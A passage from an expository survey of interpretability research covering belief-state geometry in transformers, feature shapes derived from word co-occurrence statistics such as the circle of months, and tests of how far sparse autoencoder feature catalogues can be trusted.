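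When *x* is above 1/3, the factor is negative (−0.2 at *x* = 0.4). The source then usually leaves its state, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1, and an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it. The weights therefore have to alternate in sign, which a single attention head can't do. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a transformer with one head represented such a source incompletely and predicted it worse. When they added a second head, one head made the positive corrections and the other made the negative ones, and the network reached the predicted geometry.

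The result about the second head is close to a prediction, since it derives how many parts a network needs from a number that describes the data. The explanation of the intermediate fractal is mostly a retrodiction. The researchers noticed the fractal in trained networks, saw that attention decayed at a suggestive rate, and then assumed that attention carried out the constrained update. They derived several further relations between the network's weights from this assumption, and most held.

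This account also begins to answer the question that editing the last layer left open, because it describes how the network constructs the belief state. It covers only part of the process, though, since nobody has derived the bending step after attention. The predicted intermediate fractal fits best when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but that probability was 0.85 in the original experiment. The correspondence also breaks down when the first layer has many heads, as in any large model.

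### Several sources at once

Realistic data would involve far more than three hidden states. If a text depended on ten independent things, each with three possible states, there would be 59,049 combinations, and a belief about all of them would not fit into the activations of most networks. But an observer could keep ten separate beliefs of two numbers each, or twenty numbers in all. Ehrlich and colleagues report that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a later paper from Simplex, found that transformers keep separate beliefs in this way for independent sources.

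Ehrlich and colleagues extended the idea to sources that influence each other. They proved that if each of two sources takes the other's output as its input, and an observer sees both outputs, her beliefs about the two stay separate as long as they start that way. They then trained transformers on groups of sources that passed letters around a ring. Covering 95% of the variation in a belief about every combination of the sources' states would have taken 19 dimensions for three sources and 52 for four. The networks had 120 dimensions available, but the number they used differed by at most one from the much smaller number predicted for separate beliefs.

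The theory also predicts that hiding information can make a network's task more complicated. If the observer sees only one of two linked sources, her beliefs about them become entangled, and the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation rises from 8 to about 22. When Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks on five randomly drawn pairs of sources, the networks that saw less used more dimensions in all ten comparisons. On average, the number rose from 16 to about 27. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not the numbers.

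To test whether the networks used the separate beliefs, the researchers replaced the belief about one source with a belief taken from another sequence. In most arrangements, this moved the output 96.5–99.6% of the way to the correct new prediction. Like Emneby and colleagues, they had to stop inverting ordinary probes, because the directions found this way sometimes had little effect. For reasons the researchers don't know, the replacement worked much less well in two arrangements that included a particular two-state source, and in one case it left the output further from the target than no edit at all.

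In 2024, Shai and colleagues left open how belief states relate to features. Separate beliefs are closer to what interpretability researchers mean by features than one belief about everything would be. A belief about one independent part of the world, stored in its own subspace, could reasonably count as a feature under several of the competing definitions. But the same data may divide into parts in more than one way, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't yet know which division a transformer will learn.

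### Belief states in large language models

Simplex has since tested the theory on models that other organisations trained on ordinary data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, 30 of which were designed for the study. The predictions of the largest language model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off, apparently because it had inferred the source from the prompt.

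Probes could then recover the belief states, with the best layer explaining 83–99% of the variation, depending on the model and the source. The activations contained more than the probabilities of the next letter for sources whose belief states do, but not for Mess3, whose belief state is equivalent to those probabilities. When Balcells and colleagues edited the activations to represent a chosen belief state, the models predicted about as well as without editing. Substituting an unrelated belief state made their predictions much worse. Some of these findings were weaker or absent in Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model. The researchers had also selected sources that the models could predict nearly optimally.

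So the theory extends beyond tiny networks trained on a single source. But the researchers knew the source and could calculate what to look for, and the prompts looked nothing like ordinary writing.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Levinson (2026), an independent researcher with funding and computing from Simplex, tried the harder case of searching Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief states about ordinary text, without knowing what the hidden states might be. The theory told him only what shape to expect. Beliefs about three possible states should fill a triangle, and beliefs about four should fill a tetrahedron.

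He began with an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 20, which has 16,384 dictionary entries. He grouped entries with related directions, fitted a triangle or similar shape to the activations that each group produced, and kept the 13 groups with the most convincing fit. When he grouped the entries at random for comparison, three of the groups passed the same screening.

A triangle can appear without any belief state, because several entries might each cover one region of it. In that case, the best single entry should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson tested this separately for positions near the corners and in the interior. Position predicted better than the best single entry for three groups near the corners and for four in the interior. Five groups passed at least one of these tests, and two passed both. None of the three random groups passed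 either test.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because a position in a triangle combines information from up to 26 entries. It could therefore beat any single entry just by combining several ordinary features. Levinson himself raises this possibility for the group with the strongest result.

He then tried to steer the model from one corner to another and had a second language model judge whether the text fitted the target corner. Only eight groups had labels clear enough for this, and neither of the two that had passed both prediction tests was among them. Most of the eight scored no better than the random groups, the best of which reached 0.358. One group scored 0.419 and had also passed the test near the corners. Its three corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person.

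Even this case is uncertain. Without steering, the judge could recognise the supposed second-person text only 7% of the time. If the second-person corner is removed, the triangle is mostly a contrast between first and third person, which a single direction could represent. Inside the triangle, where a mixture of states should matter most, the best single entry predicted better than the position did.

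Levinson calls his results preliminary and says they do not confirm that Gemma tracks belief states. To check that, researchers would need to compare the model's position in the triangle with the correct value of the hidden variable at each point in ordinary text, but no dataset yet labels that variable reliably.

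## Features predicted from word statistics

The hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, but we can count how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues use these counts to derive the shape that the representations of related words will form. Their main example is the months of the year, which form a circle.

### From counts to vectors

The derivation applies to *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that simple language models such as word2vec assign to words. Unlike a transformer, word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes apart the vectors of unrelated words, so everything the model learns comes from counts of word pairs.

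Karkada and colleagues took their counts from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. They counted two words as a pair if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of all pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and $P_i$ is the frequency of word *i*, then unrelated words should have $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* measures how far each pair departs from this:

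$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Two words that appear together exactly as often as expected by chance score 0. They score 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as expected, −0.67 if half as often, and −2 if never.

Training approximately finds vectors whose inner products match these scores. With a limited number of dimensions, the best match comes from the leading *eigenvectors* of *M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its pattern when multiplied by *M* and only changes in size, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Coordinate μ of word *i* is then

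$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\;v_\mu(i)$$

where $v_\mu$ is the eigenvector with the μ-th largest eigenvalue. Karkada and other co-authors had established this in 2025. It is already a prediction of what word2vec will learn, and nobody has to choose a concept first. But a computer has to find the eigenvectors, and each one is a list of 25,000 numbers without a label.

### Why the months form a circle

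Karkada and colleagues derive a shape by hand for a small family of words by assuming that the family's counts have a symmetry. For the months, they assume that co-occurrence depends only on the interval between them, so January and February should be about as closely associated as November and December. This is called *translation symmetry*, because moving every month forward by the same amount changes nothing. The score for two months *d* months apart is then some function *C*(*d*), with *C*(*d*) = *C*(−*d*).

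Suppose we give month *m* the value cos(2π*nm*/12), a wave that repeats *n* times a year. Multiplying by *M* turns the value for month *m* into

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n(m+d)}{12} \;=\; \cos\frac{2\pi nm}{12}\,\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi nd}{12}$$

The two sides are equal because the sine parts of the terms for *d* and −*d* cancel. The sum on the right doesn't depend on *m*, so the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. A sine wave of the same frequency is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The coordinates therefore come in pairs of equal size, one a cosine and one a sine. For *n* = 1, the pair puts the twelve months evenly around a circle in calendar order. For *n* = 2, the months go around twice, so January and July land in the same place.

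Networks learn these same waves for clock arithmetic, but here the symmetry comes from how people write about the year rather than from an addition task.

### The size of each circle

The co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues treat the year as a loop of length 2 and write σ for the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. They then derive the amplitude of each wave. For a large number of evenly spaced dates, it is

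$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

If σ is 0.5, which corresponds to three months, the squared amplitude is 1/(1 + 2.47*n*²). Dividing by the total over all frequencies gives each circle's share of the variance. An exact formula for a finite number of words gives slightly different shares for twelve months.

| Waves per year | Squared amplitude | Share of variance, many dates | Share of variance, twelve months |
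|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 54% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 8% | 10% |

A plot of the two largest directions therefore shows a plain circle. A third direction adds part of the twice-yearly wave, which bends the circle into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringle. The waves' shares of the variance depend on how people write. If co-occurrence fell off five times faster, the first circle would account for only about 20% of the variance in the many-dates limit.

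### Checks against trained models

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the Wikipedia counts and compared the resulting curve with the word embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The embeddings and the activations both had the predicted loop. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the word-embedding test on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average score for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months, so the symmetry is only approximate. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second, where perfect symmetry would give 30 and 60.

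The theory roughly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size. The simple derivation assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia data are negative.

Historical years need a slightly different derivation because they don't form a cycle. The theory predicts an open curve, again made of waves. It also predicts that plotting any two of the coordinates against each other will produce a *Lissajous curve*, the path of a point that swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in the embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that the interval between two years no longer determines how often they appear together.

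The theory also gives a new result about linear probes, which researchers had found could read a year, or a city's latitude and longitude, from a few of a language model's leading directions. According to the theory, each extra direction adds a faster wave and therefore finer detail. The squared error of the best probe should shrink roughly as $r^{-1/D}$, where *r* is the number of directions and *D* is the number of coordinates to decode. Halving the squared error should therefore take twice as many directions for years and four times as many for positions on a map. In a test on the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate.

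### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear together by setting every month–month entry of *M* to zero, the value it would have if months appeared together only as often as expected by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences that contain two months, but deleting real sentences would also change how often months appear with other words. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then computed, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted scores.

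The circle survives because the embeddings have only 1,000 dimensions, so they have to rely on patterns that many words share. With enough dimensions to reproduce the edited matrix exactly, they would reproduce the zeros too, and the circle would be lost.

Karkada and colleagues think the shared pattern is the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and words such as "beach" and "hurricane" have seasons too. In their model, each word has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability of appearing at time *t* is

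$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1+g(t-t_i)\bigr]$$

where *g* peaks at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If words appear independently once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. The translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model instead of an assumption.

This also explains why the circle survived. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays fixed. With 1,000 seasonal words, the matrix for those words has a million entries, and only 144 of them are for pairs of months. In a further test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of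 helper words.

The experiment shows that the circle is better described as the positions of the twelve month names on a seasonal pattern that runs through much of the vocabulary. A theorist who examined only sentences about months would have missed most of the cause.

### Hierarchies

Some concepts belong to a hierarchy rather than on a line or a loop, as owls are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same method to such hierarchies. They take the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words, and measure the distance between two words by the number of links between them. On average, words that are closer in the hierarchy appear together more often.

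A hierarchy of words might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". If co-occurrence depends only on distance in this hierarchy, swapping the plant and animal branches leaves *M* unchanged. *M* therefore has eigenvectors that are positive on one branch and negative on the other. It also has eigenvectors that separate flowers from trees, or birds from fish, and are zero everywhere else.

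Nava and Wyart prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading splits go from coarse to fine. In their fit for organisms, the score falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each link. For the seven-word tree, the plant–animal split then has an eigenvalue of 2.7, and each finer split has an eigenvalue of 1.8. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is positive on every word, so it doesn't separate the words into groups.

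The researchers tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. Both the word2vec embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, matched the predicted directions much better than they did after the words were shuffled.

Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier found that the direction from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly at right angles to the direction for the general concept. This would let a model change a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from co-occurrence alone, so the angles are weak evidence for a special mechanism. Nava and Wyart also say that function does not drive the geometry, but their experiment shows only that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern. Another cause could also contribute in a language model.

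### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues generalise the theory to any symmetry that forms a group, using irreducible representations in place of waves. In one example, they treat the chords in Bach's chorales as words. Moving all the chords up by the same amount, or exchanging major and minor chords by turning them upside down, hardly changes how often pairs of chords appear together. They derive the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, from this symmetry, and the learned positions match it almost perfectly. Other researchers had already found the circle in embeddings of chords from popular songs.

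The night sky example comes closer to a new prediction. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts that the sphere is the first of several sets of patterns, much as the circle is the first of several waves. Storan and colleagues looked for the later sets in the already published activations and found them in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

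The researchers checked the symmetry in the activations themselves rather than deriving it from the models' training text. This makes the test partly circular, because it shows that one feature of the geometry implies another. Their evidence from text is weaker. In a general sample of Wikipedia, how often two objects appeared together was almost unrelated to their positions in the sky. Only four of 24 astronomy books passed a test for such a relationship, and the researchers used those four. Embeddings from these books formed a rough sphere, as one would expect if a sphere requires text that describes the sky by position.

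### A known shape and a chosen concept

Researchers had seen the circle of months before anyone derived it from word counts, so the derivation is a retrodiction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension, and found circles for the months and the days of the week. The decoding rate and the Lissajous curves have a better claim to be predictions, because they follow from the theory in ways that earlier researchers had not described. The circle's survival without the month–month counts has a weaker claim, because Karkada and colleagues present it as a surprise that they then explained.

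The theorist also supplies much of the answer by choosing the twelve months, deciding that they belong on a loop, and estimating σ from their counts. Nava and Wyart similarly take their hierarchy from a database that people compiled. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose families of words whose statistics clearly have a symmetry, and that many others will have none.

Computing the eigenvectors of the whole matrix avoids the need to choose a concept, but someone then has to look at them to find out what they mean. So the theory can predict all the directions in a word embedding without naming them, or predict the shape of a concept that a person has picked out. It can't yet predict from text alone that the model will have a feature for the time of year.

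### Whether a model uses the circle

We may correctly predict a feature's shape and still know little about how a model computes with it. A language model could work out which month comes six months after August by rotating halfway round its circle of months. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for such questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B has the circle but instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

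The main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Copying the relevant activations from a question about six months after August into an ordinary addition problem tended to make the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying them from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. The model did the addition at layer 18, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. The answer's position on the circle of months became readable only at layers 22 to 25.

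The two findings may be compatible, because moving a month on the circle could change which month the model reads, even if the model then adds the months as numbers. But nobody could have derived the decimal method from how often months appear together, and anyone who assumed that this model computed with the predicted circle would have been wrong.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the space between the points on a circle means anything. They fitted a smooth ring through the seven days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an early activation around it at constant speed. The model's later activations and output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. If the ring were continuous, a point between Wednesday and Thursday might represent Wednesday evening. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activations along the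 ring, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Steering along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

This limits what a researcher can conclude from the predicted curve. The formula has a value at every point on the circle, but in a language model most of those points may represent nothing. This doesn't refute Karkada and colleagues, because their theory gives positions for words. They filled in the yearly loop of their word embeddings by treating each date, such as "January 1", as a separate word.

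### Features that depend on context

Word embeddings can't handle a word with two meanings. "May" is also a verb, which pulls its vector off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions for the months. Gemma 2 2B had the same problem when its prompt was just the name of a month. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how this happens, which they list as a limitation. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out entirely. They also tested Gemma's unembedding vectors, which are the same in every sentence, so their results don't show what happens in context.

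Pair counts also ignore order. "January, February" and "February, January" add to the same entry of *M*, so the theory determines the circle only up to rotation and reflection, not which direction around it is forward in time. A model needs that direction to predict which month comes after August.

Some features don't correspond to any word in the text. The model represents the running count of characters in a line along a rippled curve, much like the one the theory predicts for historical years. But the model has to compute that count for each new line, and the text rarely states it, so *M* has no row for the theory to derive the curve from.

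There is still some reason to expect word statistics to matter in large models. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which transformers learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. On this view, pairwise statistics determine a rough initial layout, and the model builds its context-dependent features on top of it. That would explain why the circle appears in Gemma at all, but it doesn't show how to derive the later features.

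Counting longer word combinations is difficult because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 25,000 words allows 625 million ordered pairs but more than 15 trillion ordered triples, and a corpus of 2.72 billion words will contain only a tiny fraction of the triples.

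## Whether a catalogue of features can be trusted without a theory

Researchers can extract features from a trained model without knowing the statistics of its training text. They can run a sparse autoencoder on any layer and get a dictionary that includes features no theorist has derived. But an autoencoder always produces a dictionary, and researchers have found several ways a dictionary can pass the usual tests without matching the model's actual features.

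### The theory inside the tool

An SAE can find a network's own features only if the activations are sums of a few directions. Barez and colleagues therefore list "sparse, linear features" as the method's assumption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

The assumption is a small theory with consequences of its own. Suppose a network has one dimension left for two features, and each appears independently with probability *p*, always at strength 1. If the network stores only one feature, it misses the other every time it appears. The two features can instead share the dimension, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, with the network ignoring values of the wrong sign when it reads each feature. It then reads both correctly unless they appear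 together, in which case they cancel and it misses both. The expected number of misses per input is *p* without sharing and 2*p*² with sharing, so sharing is better when *p* is below 1/2. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, sharing reduces the misses from 100 to 2 per 10,000 inputs on average.

The argument predicts that rare features in a network will share dimensions. It also suggested a tool, because neuroscientists and engineers already had methods for separating sparse sums into their components.

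LawrenceC had this example in mind when comparing the toy models favourably with all of deep learning theory. But the argument takes the features as given, so someone cataloguing features can rely on it without accepting anything like learning mechanics, as long as the assumption holds for their model.

### Entries that absorb other entries

Even if a network's features are sparse and linear, the SAE's training objective may reward a different set of features. Barez and colleagues describe a dictionary entry for words that start with S. The entry does not activate on "short" because another entry, specific to that word, activates instead. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

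This happens because the penalty can be lower when one entry combines two directions. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and the rest of its information about "short" as two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. An SAE with one entry for each direction has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. An SAE with a single entry pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2 on that entry, so its penalty is only about 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the single entry, and anyone who uses the "starts with S" entry as a detector will miss "short".

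Researchers can catch absorption by training an ordinary probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the entry doesn't. This requires labelled examples of the concept, so the check doesn't work for a feature nobody has thought of.

A related problem is that entries split in larger dictionaries. An entry that responds to "bank" in every sense may split usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or it may split into entries that merely detect the token. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE entries are therefore not canonical units. Researchers can't use reconstruction error to determine the right dictionary size, since extra entries usually reduce the error whether or not they correspond to anything.

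### The same network with different seeds

An SAE starts from random weights, so a simple test is to train it again from different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries this way on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They also found that features differed between runs in several layers of three language models. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

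Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features change between training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the activations of GPT-2's layer 7, using the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature within about 46 degrees of it. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

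| Type of SAE | Entries active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on size (as described earlier) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps only the 64 largest entries) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

With more training, the share of unstable features in the TopK dictionaries fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to spelling and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

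The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time. An entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because each run could cover the plane with different directions. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

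As a partial remedy, they pooled the dictionaries from several runs, kept the entries most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The resulting catalogue is more reproducible, but a reproducible entry could still be wrong. Every run uses the same penalty, which encourages absorption, so runs with different seeds may well produce the same mistake.

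### Labels for random features

Researchers often use language models to label the features in a catalogue. One model describes what the passages that activate a feature have in common, and another uses that description to predict which new passages will activate it. Korznikov and colleagues use 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that this kind of test can succeed on SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on its input, so an entry can respond to one word and receive an accurate label, but that label isn't evidence of anything the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2, the labels could again score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.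 It is therefore useful to train several SAEs and check which features are stable, as well as scoring the labels.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed every dictionary direction at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. An ordinary SAE scored 0.90 for its labels, and the looser version scored 0.88. The two were also close when they used a single entry to detect a concept such as sentiment (0.72 for the ordinary SAE and 0.69 for the looser version), and when they used entries to edit one fact about a city without changing others (0.72 and 0.73).

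These results are less damning than they look, because the looser version could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with something perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with any given feature. The version with fixed directions is a fairer test of randomness, and it did worse at editing (0.57 to 0.62) and explained much less of the variance. But it matched the ordinary SAE at detecting concepts at one sparsity level (both scored 0.70). With so many entries to choose from, one will often respond to the right texts by chance.

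### Curved features in pieces

The problems so far would arise even if every feature were a straight direction, but curved features cause another. If only one entry can be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the variance around a circle unexplained, eight leave 5%, and twenty-four leave 0.6%. Adding another entry always explains a little more, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests that SAEs may use entries this way instead of representing rarer features.

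Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how five types of SAE represent curved features in Llama-3.1-8B. A small group of dictionary entries could in principle span a whole curved feature, but the SAEs they trained spread each one over many partly redundant entries. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A researcher who read the labels one at a time could easily miss that the model represents years along a curve.

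A theorist who has derived the curve knows that these entries belong together. But Bhalla and colleagues also found groups without deriving anything, by estimating how strongly each pair of entries tends to activate together or exclude each other after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour, as well as an unexpected one that seemed to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers regard the method as an unreliable workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for curved features directly.

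For some concepts, a dictionary of separate entries may even be right. Bhalla and colleagues report that moving the activations from Wednesday towards Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly, which seems to conflict with the abrupt switches between days that Gupta and colleagues found in the same model. If the points between the days mean nothing, a dictionary with one entry per day leaves out very little.

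### Testing the tool on known features

Hospitals check MRI scanners by scanning a *phantom*, an object whose contents they know exactly. Interpretability researchers can do the same by running their tool on features they already know. They then need two numbers:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true features that some entry matches}}{\text{all true features}}$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{entries that match no true feature}}{\text{all entries}}$$

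Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at once. The test was easy because the activations were exactly the sparse sums that SAEs are designed to decompose, and the researchers gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active entries to a whole batch of inputs instead of each one, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Yet it explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would take as a fairly good sign.

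They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models, so that the most common appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three in a million. TopK's recall fell to 43%. The other three types explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The researchers did not report a false discovery rate, but a dictionary of 3,200 entries that recovers at most 9% of 3,200 features must consist mostly of duplicates and entries that match no feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger benchmark of this kind, includes a score for duplication.

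Such a test doesn't require a theory of learning, because the researchers wrote the features into the network themselves. For the same reason, it can't show how the tool handles features in the form that training gives them. To test that, researchers need a trained network whose features someone has derived.

Levinson ran a test like this before he searched Gemma for belief states. He trained a small transformer on a source made of five independent hidden processes. Each of the source's 432 tokens carried information about all five, which made them hard to separate. His method found all five processes without labels, but it recovered their shapes with only moderate accuracy. The average fit on new data was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

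His later comparison with random groups in Gemma is the best guide to false discoveries. Three random groups passed the screening. If chance also accounted for three of his 13 real groups, nearly a quarter of the real groups would be spurious.

Networks that learn clock arithmetic could also serve as phantoms, since He and colleagues derive that each neuron ends up with one frequency. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) used the known frequencies to label the features that another feature-finding tool extracted from a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The next step would be to count how many of the network's frequencies a tool finds and how many of the tool's features match none of them.

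This use of a predictive theory is modest, because the theory only has to work for the small network in the test. A cataloguer can accept it without believing that anyone will ever derive the features of a large language model. A tool that does well on five independent processes may still do badly on ordinary text, where there are far more features and most are rare. A poor score is more informative, because there is little reason to expect a complete catalogue elsewhere from a tool that misses most features when its assumptions hold exactly.

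### Validation by intervention

Many cataloguers would reply that they test features by changing them and observing the effect, so they don't ask anyone to trust an SAE's dictionary untested. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the associated behaviour, and neither intervention should affect anything else. A researcher can run all three without knowing how training produced the feature.

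Joshi and colleagues explain what each kind of evidence can support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she can conclude that the intervention works under the conditions she tested. She can't yet conclude that she has found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). By this standard, a researcher with an accurate label for a catalogue entry knows only when that entry activates.

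Interventions can also mislead. In an example Hu and colleagues take from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region. Language models can show the opposite problem. When researchers remove an attention head, later components sometimes compensate, so a head that normally matters may look unimportant. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. A wrong account is much less likely to pass this test than to pass a simple check for any effect.

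Better mathematics can also help with uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs, but the researcher knows this in advance. Barez and colleagues report another approach, which retrains the language model together with its SAE and keeps the dictionary directions perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description. The resulting catalogue describes the retrained model rather than the original.

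None of this requires a theory of which features networks learn. Careful interventions are good evidence that a particular feature affects a particular behaviour, and deriving the feature from the training data would add little. The fact that another SAE would have divided the same region differently matters less for this kind of claim.

### Features that are not in the catalogue

Interventions on dictionary entries can't show that the dictionary is complete, because a missing feature has no entry to test. Missing features do add to the reconstruction error, but rare ones add very little. Suppose that 20 features of similar strength are active on a typical input, and another feature appears once in 100,000 inputs. The rare feature contributes about one part in two million of the total variance. An SAE could miss a thousand features like this, and its reconstruction error would rise by only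 0.05% of the total variance.

A cataloguer might instead estimate the number of missing features. Ecologists do this for animals by catching two samples and counting the individuals that appear in both. If two dictionaries of 131,000 entries share 30% of their features, the same calculation gives a total of about 437,000. But the method assumes that all features are equally easy to find, and SAEs are much worse at finding rare ones, which would make the estimate too low. Many of the entries that differ may also be alternative descriptions of the same region, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, which would make it too high.

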